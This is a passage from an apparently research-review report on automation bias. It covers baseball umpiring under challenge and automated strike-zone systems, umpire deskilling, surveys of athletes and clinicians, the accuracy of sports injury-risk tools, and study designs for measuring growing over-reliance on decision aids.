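A baseball umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. If the pitch misses the zone and the batter does not swing, the umpire calls it a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. Under Major League Baseball's new challenge system, each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

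Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season up to 24 August. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Like the 95.1% in football, this figure is not an error rate, because players challenged only about 5% of the calls open to them and picked ones that looked wrong. Many mistakes also went unchallenged. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31% to 65%.

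For each edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply they switched. In signal detection terms, the position of the switch is the cut-off and its sharpness reflects discrimination. In 2026 the called zone shrank towards the automated zone more than expected from the trend since 2015, particularly at the bottom edge and the edge farthest from the batter. Sharpness stayed close to its existing trend.

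The result was fewer pitches wrongly called strikes. Among four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch in the data, that crossed within three inches of an edge of the strike zone, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of those outside the zone between 2015 and 2025, and on 25.0% in 2026. For fastballs inside the zone, the share wrongly called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrongly called strikes fell by half, but the share wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

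The threat of a challenge may not explain the change, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. The automated zone is as wide as the plate and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against this zone and adjusted for the differences between official definitions, but they could not fully separate the effect of the new zone from that of the new review system. Every umpire started under both on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The change may also have begun earlier. The fan site FanSided reports that umpires were already calling fewer borderline strikes in 2025, which could reflect anticipation of the new system or something unrelated.

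The direction of the change is another reason for doubt. Batters challenge strikes, while balls are challenged by pitchers and catchers, who used their challenges more readily. An umpire who wanted only to avoid being overturned would therefore have called more strikes. Umpires called fewer, as one would expect if they were learning the new zone. Almog and colleagues note that challenge pressure may still matter within a game, citing a 2026 study by Michopoulos and colleagues in which umpires' cut-offs shifted when one side posed a greater threat of a challenge than the other.

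Umpires also responded to individual reversals. Lee and colleagues compared calls after a reversal with calls after a challenge that the system rejected. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to contract, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure (p = 0.145). The zone did not clearly move at the other edges. Neither response was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small lasting effect.

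Umpires have long called a wider strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and a narrower one when the batter has two strikes and no balls. This difference remained under the challenge system in 2026, although the called zone shrank in both situations.

### Korea's fully automated calls

Korea's top baseball league handed every ball and strike call to a tracking system in 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, examined more than 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026. On pitches near the edge of the zone, human umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Neither tendency was detectable once the system made the calls.

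The change also removed the benefit of framing, a catcher's skill at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Some catchers had been consistently better at this than others under human umpires, but differences between catchers were indistinguishable from chance under the automated system. Star batters lost a small advantage on borderline calls too. Cho and Lee estimate that these advantages had been worth only a few runs per player each season.

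Calls agreed with the automated zone 91.6% of the time in 2023 and 98.6% in 2024. The increase shows how completely the automated zone replaced the one umpires had been using, but it doesn't fairly compare human and machine accuracy. In 2023 the umpires were not working to the automated zone, which is four centimetres wider than the plate and scales with each batter's registered height. From 2024 the system's call was right by definition, so the 1.4% disagreement mainly reflects the limits of the researchers' reconstruction of the zone.

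According to Cho and Lee, the league gave the judgement entirely to the system, and nobody can challenge its calls. Popular Science makes the system sound like a decision aid, describing an umpire who receives its data and announces a call "based on the additional analysis". Because the umpire only announces the system's calls, there is no human decision that automation bias could affect. The same would be true of a doctor whose hospital required a signature under every software diagnosis, although patients might reasonably think the signature meant that the doctor had assessed the diagnosis.

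Automation also quickly led pitchers to throw higher, where the system's zone favoured them more than the umpires' zone had. The share of pitches in or above the upper third of the zone rose from 30.2% in 2023 to 34.6% in 2024. Some pitchers had already been throwing higher, so the acceleration came mainly from left-handers. Cho and Lee found no sign that batters changed how they decided when to swing.

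### Umpires after the earpiece goes silent

Korean umpires now relay a machine's calls and no longer make their own, so the Korean records can't show whether they have lost the ability to. The US minor leagues offer a better test. They introduced automated calls in one league in 2021 and another in 2022, and umpires moved between leagues with and without them. Cho (not the Cho of the Korean study) used more than 62,000 minor- and major-league games from 2017 to 2023 to compare umpires before, during and after a period of receiving automated calls through an earpiece. Umpires who never used the earpiece served as the comparison group.

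| Period | Change in accuracy from before the earpiece (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Working with the earpiece | +6.4 |
| First game without it, after a full season with it | −3.6 |
| Middle of the season without it | −1.7 |
| End of the season without it | −1.0 |

On average, umpires were 2.0 percentage points less accurate after the earpiece than before it. Umpires without it called about 93% of pitches correctly, so this drop means roughly nine errors per 100 calls instead of seven. Cho compares the drop with the gap between a median umpire and one near the bottom 5%. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on pitches that were harder to judge.

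Lack of practice seems to explain only part of the decline. The minor leagues cancelled their 2020 season because of Covid-19, while the Major League played a shortened one. In their first month back, minor-league umpires were 0.8 points less accurate than expected from the Major League comparison, a marginally significant difference. Accuracy therefore appears to have fallen less after a year without calling pitches than after a year of hearing the automated calls. The comparison is rough because a first-month figure includes some recovery that a first-game figure does not.

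The effect appeared so quickly that a lapse in attention seems more plausible than a simple loss of skill. In 2023 the two leagues at the highest minor-league level used automated calls from Tuesday to Thursday and human calls for the rest of the week. After one game with the earpiece, umpires were 0.3 points less accurate, which was again only marginally significant. The decline was 1.2 points after two consecutive games and 1.0 after three. An experienced umpire is unlikely to forget how to judge a pitch in two games. A lapse in attention was also the more plausible explanation for the Polish colonoscopy doctors after three months with detection software.

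The decline extended to first base, where umpires judge whether a runner is safe and the strike zone plays no part. When umpires who had used the earpiece worked there, teams requested 0.1 more video reviews per game, a 44% increase, and the whole increase came from calls that the review overturned. Carrying the automated zone over into other games therefore can't explain the whole decline. It might explain some of the apparent mistakes on balls and strikes, because from July 2021 the automated zone was wider and shorter than the one in other games.

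The way pitches were measured could explain some of the main result. In parks without tracking cameras, league staff plotted each pitch by hand and may have placed doubtful pitches to match the umpire's call. If so, an umpire's accuracy would appear to fall after a move to a park with cameras, even if it had not changed. This problem does not affect the 2023 comparison, which used only parks with cameras.

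Cho also reports that the most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points of accuracy, while less skilled ones lost a statistically insignificant 0.9. Some of that gap could be regression to the mean, as with the Polish colonoscopy centres that started with the highest detection rates. The sample was also small, with only 17 umpires using the earpiece in 2021 and 66 in 2022, many of them for ten games or fewer.

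### What carries over to advice shown before a decision

The minor-league umpires' situation is the most similar to that of radiologists using clot-detection software, because the umpires heard the system's answer before announcing a call. Their results support the concern that people who work with an aid perform worse without it. Their partial recovery over a season is consistent with the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no lasting loss among doctors who had stopped using the software. Both results suggest that measured unaided skill depends heavily on how recently the person used the aid.

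Tennis officials changed their calls without seeing any advice, apparently because review had changed the consequences of each kind of mistake. Fear of being sued for dismissing a correct flag could influence radiologists in the same way, and might account for some of the rise in accepted lung-clot flags.

A radiology department could cause a similar shift if it checked signed reports with software and told radiologists only about the clots they had missed. Radiologists would then have a reason to report more doubtful shadows as clots. Unnecessary treatment could increase even if overall accuracy stayed the same or improved, just as the tennis officials' overall accuracy did not show the rise in mistaken "in" calls.

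The lack of evidence that officials became careless under Hawk-Eye is a poor guide to whether radiologists keep searching scans that the software has not flagged. Line judges had to watch the ball because nobody had told them where it landed, whereas a radiologist who has seen a grey marker already has an answer.

Tracking systems are also far more accurate at their narrow task than most clinical or injury-risk software. An umpire who repeats every automated call will almost never be wrong, so these records contain too few machine errors to estimate how often umpires accept wrong calls. A team doctor's injury score is much less reliable, and the doctor has to weigh it against an examination of the player.

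When players challenge a call, the official learns within seconds whether it was right, in front of the players and the crowd. Even so, the adjustments baseball umpires made after individual reversals had faded by the next game. Radiologists usually learn about a missed clot much later, if at all, so they have less chance to correct themselves.

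## Surveys of athletes, coaches and clinicians

Records of decisions show what people did with an aid's output but rarely why. Surveys and interviews can supply reasons, and they can include people whose decisions nobody records, such as athletes who follow an app's training advice. But people can report only what they notice. Participants in the eardrum experiment were as confident with wrong advice as without it, so they could hardly have said how often the AI misled them.

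### Athletes who use AI training advice

Chen (2026), in *Association pathways between AI training recommendation dependence and athletes' psychological characteristics*, surveyed 381 competitive athletes in China, aged 16 to 25, in sports including rowing and gymnastics. All used systems that turn training data into recommendations, such as reducing the day's training load. The athletes rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

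| Scale | Example statement, paraphrased | Average score | Link to the next scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI recommendations | I usually put the AI's advice first when deciding whether to change my training | 3.18 | 0.56 |
| Outsourcing of body signals | I would rather let the AI decide whether I am tired | 3.11 | 0.39 |
| Reduced sense of control | I am less and less sure that I can trust my own judgement about training | 3.04 | 0.53 |
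| Hesitation | Even when I feel unwell, I wait for the system or the data before changing my training | 2.97 | 0.44 |
| Reduced self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) | Without the AI, I lack confidence in planning my training | 2.93 | – |

A link of 0.56 means that athletes who scored one standard deviation higher on dependence scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on outsourcing, after adjustment for age, training history and similar factors. Chen proposes that the five scales form a chain in which dependence eventually leads to lower confidence. Multiplying the four links gives the whole chain a strength of only 0.05. The simple correlation between dependence and reduced self-efficacy was 0.22, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

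The survey cannot show whether dependence on AI or self-doubt came first, because athletes answered every question at the same time. Those who already doubted their own judgement may have turned to the AI for reassurance. The statistical model cannot establish the order either, because it linked every scale to all the later ones and would fit the data equally well with the scales in any order. Some of the correlation may also come from similar wording. One statement on the dependence scale, about finding it hard to assess one's training status without AI, is very close to the self-efficacy statement in the table.

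A single survey also cannot show growth over time, although Chen asked athletes how long they had used such systems. Outsourcing scores were about 0.09 points higher among those who had used them for six months to a year than among newer users, and another 0.09 points higher after more than a year (p = 0.025). Longer use was not significantly associated with more hesitation or less confidence. These figures compare different people, and the sample probably missed athletes who had stopped using a system. The 0.09-point differences also hold dependence constant, so if dependence grows with use, they leave out part of the change.

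Athletes may also be right to trust the system's assessment of their recovery over their own sensations. The survey did not measure whether the system's recommendations were good.

Researchers can establish the direction of causation by assigning access to AI at random. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students, all of whom received AI tips at key moments. Students who could also request help whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who could not. Because this option was assigned at random, a prior lack of confidence is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment measured learning but did not test whether students accepted wrong advice.

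### What clinicians say about their colleagues

Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 people who worked in cancer care and one medical AI developer. Most welcomed the tools, but a few had noticed automation bias in colleagues. One described "a tendency among some reviewers to just buy the AI's decision". Interviewees thought some colleagues trusted the AI more than their own judgment, while others found it easier to click and move on than to check. These explanations call for different remedies, since better information about the AI's errors might help the first group but would not make checking any easier for the second.

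Asking about colleagues spares interviewees the embarrassment of admitting their own lapses, but an observer cannot tell whether a colleague who accepts a flag quickly had already reached the same conclusion. Khumalo and Alaqra also chose interviewees for their knowledge of AI in cancer care, so the interviews cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Some interviewees said reliance grew over time: clinicians might be anxious about using an AI tool at first, then become uneasy when it had not reviewed an examination. This is a first-hand account of a change that can only be inferred from hospital records, but the change may reflect automation bias, or clinicians may have learned that they had good reason to rely on the tool. Interviewees also said that AI sometimes finds cancers that several clinicians have missed, which is a good reason to want it to review an examination. They worried most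 about younger doctors, and suggested having them redo the AI's work for practice.

In larger surveys, trust in AI and worry about over-reliance are both common. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of 57 clinicians agreed that over-reliance puts patients at risk. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 49% said they strongly trusted AI recommendations, but only 5.5% strongly agreed that AI would improve patient outcomes in the long run. Answers depend heavily on the question, so a rise in reported trust between two surveys could come from a change in wording.

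Attitudes may not predict behaviour either. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who viewed AI more positively did not follow its useless patient labels more closely than other physicians did.

### What coaches expect

Coaches often comment on tools they have not yet used. The Open University's *Will we ever be able to trust an AI sports coach?* (2025) reports a small study of coaches, athletes and academics in trampolining. AI could already classify jumps, but tools that suggest improvements were still in development. The study distinguished an AI aid, which a coach uses, from an AI system that acts as the coach. Two-thirds of participants had reservations about AI. Many coaches still liked the idea of an aid that could plan sessions or spot a misplaced foot at take-off, but one said that AI should not decide when an athlete moves on to a harder skill. These coaches preferred AI that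 assists them to AI that replaces them, but this does not show that they would notice when an aid was wrong.

For *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo*, Baykan, Jamal Eddine and Gide (2026) interviewed 23 university coaches and 30 athletes in Turkey. Coaches saw AI as useful for planning training and studying opponents. Their main worry about training was that AI would produce an incorrect programme, and some feared that athletes would follow the machine without question. These concerns closely describe a commission error, but the coaches were predicting it, and several said they knew little or nothing about AI.

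Baykan and colleagues cite *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, a survey of 119 people in Austria in which users of AI-generated plans trusted them more than non-users did. Using the plans may have built trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try them, and comparing users with non-users does not show which happened.

### How injury-risk and training-load tools work

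In *Artificial intelligence and wearables in sport*, Alkasasbeh, Amawi and colleagues (2026) describe tools that combine data from satellite trackers, motion sensors, heart-rate monitors and sleep trackers. In *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026) studied SupportPrim PT, which recommends treatments to physiotherapists based on similar patients who did well.

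| Tool | What it takes in | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury-risk model | Training load, past injuries, movement or strength tests, sometimes sleep and stress | A player's risk of injury | Team doctor, physiotherapist or coach |
| Training-load tool | Distance, speed, heart rate, sleep | An estimate of fatigue or readiness, sometimes with a suggested change in training | Coach, fitness staff or athlete |
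| Return-to-play monitoring | Measurements taken since the injury, and the player's results from before it | A comparison that shows how far the player has recovered | Medical and performance staff |
| Physiotherapy aid | The patient's details and records of similar patients | A treatment recommendation | Physiotherapist and patient |

An injury-risk model learns from past records of players, some of whom were later injured. Many models combine the predictions of a large set of decision trees, which sort players by questions such as whether they have had a hamstring injury before. The model uses only what the club has measured, so it may lack information that a physiotherapist has, such as that a player is hiding pain to keep a place in the team.

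Several people may see the same score before a decision. If the doctor, the physiotherapist and the coach all lean towards resting a player, they may treat their agreement as three independent opinions when they are all relying on that score.

### How well the tools predict

Of 18 studies published between 2015 and March 2026 that used AI to predict sports injuries, only one had a low risk of bias under PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction research. Most researchers tested their model only on data from the same source they had used to build it, which tends to exaggerate accuracy. Many also did not explain how they had kept later information out of earlier predictions. A club cannot rely on the published accuracy of a tool if the study had a high risk of bias, though the tool may still be useful.

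Lindskog, Heder Ternell and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine*, found similar weaknesses in 97 studies, which also covered recovery times and diagnosis from scans. Only one study had tried to use a model to prevent injuries. Researchers also seldom reported calibration, or whether the stated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 players it gives a 20% risk will get injured. Without that check, a team doctor cannot know whether the true risk is closer to 5% or 40%, or how much weight to give the prediction.

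Overall accuracy can be misleading because injuries are rare. Merrigan and colleagues' model of leg injuries in female college athletes was 85.6% accurate but identified none of the injuries in the test data, so a model that always predicted "no injury" would have been at least as accurate.

*A review of machine learning applications in soccer* (2022) reports that football injury models identified between 15.2% and 55.6% of injuries and correctly cleared between 74.2% and 97.7% of players who stayed healthy. The table combines the ends of these ranges into three hypothetical tools and applies them to a hypothetical club whose records cover 1,000 player-weeks (one player for one week each) and include 20 injuries.

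| Tool | Injuries flagged | False alarms | Injuries missed | Share of flags followed by injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 55.6%, clears 97.7% | 11 | 23 | 9 | 33% |
| Catches 55.6%, clears 74.2% | 11 | 253 | 9 | 4% |
| Catches 15.2%, clears 97.7% | 3 | 23 | 17 | 12% |

A team doctor who rested every flagged player would lose 34 player-weeks with the first tool and 264 with the second, to protect the same 11 players. A doctor who cleared everyone else without an examination would miss nine injuries with either of those tools and 17 with the third. The same deference therefore does far more harm with a weak tool. Yet even the third tool is right about 98% of the time when it raises no flag, because so few players get injured in any week, so staff could easily come to trust it in those cases.

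A false alarm in this table can still be good advice, since a player at high risk may avoid injury, sometimes because staff acted on the flag.

Clubs that buy a commercial tool may be unable to examine its accuracy. Bullock, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine Deserve a Red Card* (2022) that developers who want to sell their models are often reluctant to disclose how they built and tested them, which prevents independent evaluation.

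### The missing experiment on sports staff

No published experiment appears to have given coaches, physiotherapists or team doctors both right and wrong algorithmic advice about athletes before they made a decision. Umpiring records cannot replace such an experiment, because tracking systems are so rarely wrong.

The nearest substitute is *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (Yang, 2026), which reports four experiments with 859 people in physical education. About a fifth were coaches, and the rest were teachers, university instructors and senior students. In the first experiment, 168 participants judged a case involving an injury-risk alert, saw a recommendation that Yang presented as coming from an AI, and then judged the case again. The average weight of advice was 0.62 when the recommendation agreed with their first judgement and 0.48 when it conflicted.

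Yang varied whether the advice agreed with participants but did not establish whether it was correct, so moving halfway towards conflicting advice could have been sensible or a mistake. The weight of advice of 0.62 is also hard to interpret, because the measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to a participant's first judgement.

In the fourth experiment, conflicting advice lowered trust by 0.81 points when the AI gave no reason, but by only 0.18 points when it gave one. Preserving trust this way helps if the advice is right but does harm if it is wrong. Yang also acknowledges that the surviving records do not show how participants were assigned to groups, so the results are tentative.

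Two other experiments gave participants only bad advice or only good advice, so neither allows a comparison between the two. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 273 people, many of them recruited through sports teams, to estimate teams' chances at the 2024 Olympics. Participants saw forecasts labelled as coming from an AI or an expert, but the researchers had deliberately set every forecast too high or too low. In a chess experiment that INSEAD Knowledge describes, about 300 players received only accurate advice.

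Until someone tests sports staff directly, clubs have to rely on evidence from medicine. The findings on medical images transfer best, because a team doctor reading a scan of a footballer's knee is doing much the same job as the clinicians who looked for torn ligaments with AI assistance. A risk score will probably also pull a physiotherapist's own estimate towards it, as the AI's figures did with pathologists. The size of this effect could be quite different, though, because the pathologists could see the tumour cells they were assessing, whereas a physiotherapist is predicting an injury that may never happen.

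Inexperienced staff may need more protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy twice as much as it lowered accuracy among participants overall. But clubs can't assume that seniority protects staff, because the most experienced doctors in the eardrum experiment lost as much accuracy as the less experienced ones.

The clinical error rates do not apply to sport, and Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram figures even to ordinary radiology. Sports staff also face pressures that the clinicians in those experiments did not. A coach who wants a striker to play in a final has a motive to accept a low risk score and dismiss a high one. Frequent false alarms could also make under-reliance a bigger problem than over-reliance, as it was after red alerts in the Kenyan clinics.

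## Field designs that can detect growing automation bias

Surveys and hospital records can show that people follow an aid more often, but not what they would have decided without it. A field study has to compare decisions made with and without the aid at least twice, soon after the aid arrives and again when people are used to it.

### What to measure

The harm from wrong advice at time *t* is

*B*(*t*) = P(error when the reviewer sees wrong advice) − P(error on the same kind of case when the advice is withheld)

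P is probability, and both probabilities refer to time *t*. The growth in harm is *B*(late) − *B*(early). "The same kind of case" means one on which the aid is also wrong, so the aid has to run silently on the cases where its advice is withheld. Otherwise researchers would compare cases the aid gets wrong with ordinary cases, which are usually easier.

The matching benefit of right advice is

*R*(*t*) = P(error when right advice is withheld) − P(error when the reviewer sees right advice)

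The table uses invented figures for an aid that is right 90% of the time. The first row describes reviewers soon after the aid is introduced, and the others describe four ways they might have changed two years later.

| | Errors when the aid is wrong (advice shown / withheld) | Errors when the aid is right (advice shown / withheld) | *B* | *R* | Errors per 1,000 cases with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
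| At the start | 40% / 30% | 10% / 20% | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| Follow all advice more | 60% / 30% | 5% / 20% | 30 | 15 | 105 |
| Follow only wrong advice more | 60% / 30% | 10% / 20% | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| Learn where the aid fails | 35% / 30% | 5% / 20% | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Lose skill | 50% / 40% | 15% / 30% | 10 | 15 | 185 |

A study that measured only *B* could not distinguish reviewers who follow all advice more from those who follow only wrong advice more, because *B* grows by 20 points in both groups. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so the first group still makes fewer errors than at the start, and its greater trust has helped overall if all errors are equally serious. The second group has become easier to mislead and gained nothing.

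Greater trust may come from reviewers no longer looking at the evidence, so researchers also need to record how much reviewers check. If checking has fallen and *B* has risen, automation bias has probably grown, whether or not the greater trust improved results overall.

Deskilling raises errors on the withheld cases. In the last row, these errors have risen by 10 points, but *B* is unchanged because errors with wrong advice have risen by the same amount. *R* has gone up, which makes the aid look more valuable, even though reviewers using it now make 55 more errors per 1,000 cases than at the start. A study that reported only *B* and *R* would miss the deskilling, so studies should also report errors on withheld cases.

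### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to estimate *B*(*t*) is to run the aid on every case and hide its output on a random sample. The cases with and without advice then come from the same period, go to the same reviewers, and otherwise differ only by chance.

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only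 if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see or influence them.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) and did not significantly change how often judges made the wrong decision.

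The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found larger changes in release decisions among people whom the assessment rated as risky. For those who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, release on a promise fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the court official saw the assessment. Yet the overall share of people who committed a new crime was almost the same with the assessment (28%) as without it (27%). Danser and colleagues suspect that the assessment was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail deterred few people. A study that measured only final outcomes could therefore miss a change in how much officials defer to the assessment.

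Both analyses compare the two groups over a whole period, so they do not show whether deference grew. Researchers could test for growth with the same design by comparing the gap between the groups in the first months with the gap in the last months.

A medical simulation has come closer to measuring *B*(*t*), though at only one point in time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant processed every conversation but displayed its suggestions only in randomly chosen ones. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. The 17-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

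The assistant suggested questions as well as diagnoses, so displaying its output could change what doctors asked, and the patients' answers could then change what it suggested. The consultations in which it made errors may therefore have differed between the two groups. Any aid that responds to the reviewer would have this problem. One of the researchers was affiliated with the assistant's developer.

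Hiding advice can itself affect a reviewer. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more conditions when they saw a message that the AI was deferring to them, and they also rated those cases as slightly harder. If a hospital explains that cases are chosen at random, a message that advice is hidden should give no hint about the patient, but a radiologist may still search more carefully without help. With clot software, the display for a withheld case would also have to look different from the grey marker that means the software found nothing.

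Researchers can randomise people instead of cases. Agweyu and colleagues did this in the Kenyan clinics because they thought clinicians who alternated between having the model and not having it could not realistically avoid carrying over what they had learned. Even so, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the model.

In a study of growing bias, that carry-over is part of what researchers want to measure, because errors on cases where the aid is withheld show how using it has affected the reviewer. But those errors could also rise because the cases have become harder. A separate group that never uses the aid would help to identify the cause, since harder cases are the likely explanation if both groups get worse, and deskilling is more plausible if only the aid's users do. A study that randomised both people and cases would therefore be more informative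 than one that randomised only people or only cases.

### When outcomes are visible for only some decisions

Nobody learns how a defendant required to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise to appear in court, or whether a player rested by the team doctor would have been injured by playing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and because of it they cannot count all of the reviewer's errors.

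Random withholding solves much of this problem. Suppose a league shows an injury-risk score for 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and hides it for another 1,000.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared and then injured | 40 | 30 |
| Cleared and stayed fit | 760 | 720 |
| Rested | 200 | 250 |

Showing doctors the score prevented 10 injuries among the players they cleared. Nobody knows how many of the rested players would have stayed fit, but random assignment made the two groups similar, so each should contain about the same number of players who would stay fit if they played. If 40 fewer of those players played when doctors saw the score, about 40 more must have rested needlessly. Showing the score therefore led to about 30 more errors overall, if a needless rest counts as much as an injury.

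Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, in general, the experiment can measure the difference between the two error rates but not either rate itself. It also gives upper and lower limits for how the aid would perform alone. In the court data, always following the assessment would have produced more errors than the judges made when predicting missed court dates or new violent crimes, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no such risk.

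Researchers can repeat the calculation for only those decisions in which the aid recommended rest, and so estimate how many extra needless rests the advice caused per 1,000 recommendations. But they cannot count how many of those recommendations were wrong, so they cannot estimate the extra errors per wrong recommendation, which *B*(*t*) requires. The rate per 1,000 recommendations could grow simply because the aid got worse.

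The calculation also assumes that the score affects injuries only through the decision to play or rest. If a physiotherapist mentions a high score to a player who then sprints less, the score may have prevented an injury without changing the decision.

### Recording a first judgement

The second-opinion format has an advantage in live care because nobody has to go without advice for long. Researchers can also randomise the order so that some reviewers get the advice first. But asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the advice can prevent the omission errors that the study is meant to detect.

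Over months, reviewers who know that advice will follow may also start to rush their first judgements to see the advice sooner. Those judgements would then get worse even if the reviewers had lost no skill.

Some people will also skip the step of forming their own opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Six physicians, all in the group that was supposed to form an opinion first, departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by giving the AI the patient's details without their own assessment. A busy department would probably have more trouble enforcing the rule.

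In a random one in ten cases, a hospital could instead ask clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice. Comparing final error rates in these cases with the rest would show how much the request changes decisions. If the difference grew over two years, it would suggest that clinicians had come to search less for evidence when they weren't asked to judge the case first.

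### Planting cases with known answers

Airports already test their security screeners with planted cases. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American system in which the conveyor belt stopped if the screener missed the item, and a message explained that the threat was fictional. This message keeps the screener from believing that a real weapon has gone through. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners also get a message when they detect a projected item or raise an alarm when none was projected.

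Planted items have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners rated 600 images from a European airport and judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

These flaws do not seem to distort the results much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that an item was easier to spot when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

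Hospitals can plant cases too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Biopsies or later scans had established that 50 showed cancer and 50 did not. The mammograms had fictitious names and dates of birth, and the software identified a case as planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. No radiologist reported noticing a planted case.

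The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary screening. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study and half of the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the same cancers there. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to cancer being rarer in ordinary screening, although the setting also changed. A laboratory test could therefore seriously underestimate how often people miss things at work.

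To estimate *B*(*t*), a hospital could plant old cases on which its aid is known to be wrong, showing radiologists the wrong output on a random half and no output on the other half. Researchers could also randomly assign the planted cases to early or late periods, so that changes in the hospital's patients could not explain growth in *B*. They could estimate *R*(*t*) the same way, using cases on which the aid is known to be right.

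The planted errors must be rare, since radiologists who keep finding mistakes will become suspicious. Evans and colleagues added cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Feedback after every missed item would also keep reminding reviewers to check, which is good training for airport screeners but would interfere with a study of growing bias. The hospital could delay the feedback until the end of the study, as long as it kept every report on a planted case out of the official record.

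A sports club cannot covertly test its staff with a fictitious player, because they know the squad. It could ask them to assess anonymised cases from other clubs, but they would know it was a test.

### Comparing sites and reviewers

When sites adopt an aid at different times, researchers can compare early and late adopters on the same date. In June 2020, the three largest sites in the lung-clot study had been using the software for about nine months, and the other five had not started. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that changed equally at every site. The comparison would have been stronger if the hospital system had chosen the order of adoption at random, because large hospitals may respond differently from small ones to events such as the pandemic.

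Once every site has the aid, the effects of time since introduction and calendar time become much harder to separate, because each site gains one year of experience with every calendar year. If errors rise by two percentage points a year at all sites, the cause could be growing reliance on the aid or another steady change, such as worsening staff shortages. The sites that started earlier may have higher error rates, but they may always have had them. Including a few sites that start very late, or never, would help to separate the two effects.

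Staggered introduction also does not hide advice within a site, so on its own it measures only the aid's total effect. If the software runs silently at sites still waiting for the aid, those sites can supply cases with the advice withheld. But the reviewers there have not yet worked with the aid, so their errors cannot be used to detect deskilling.

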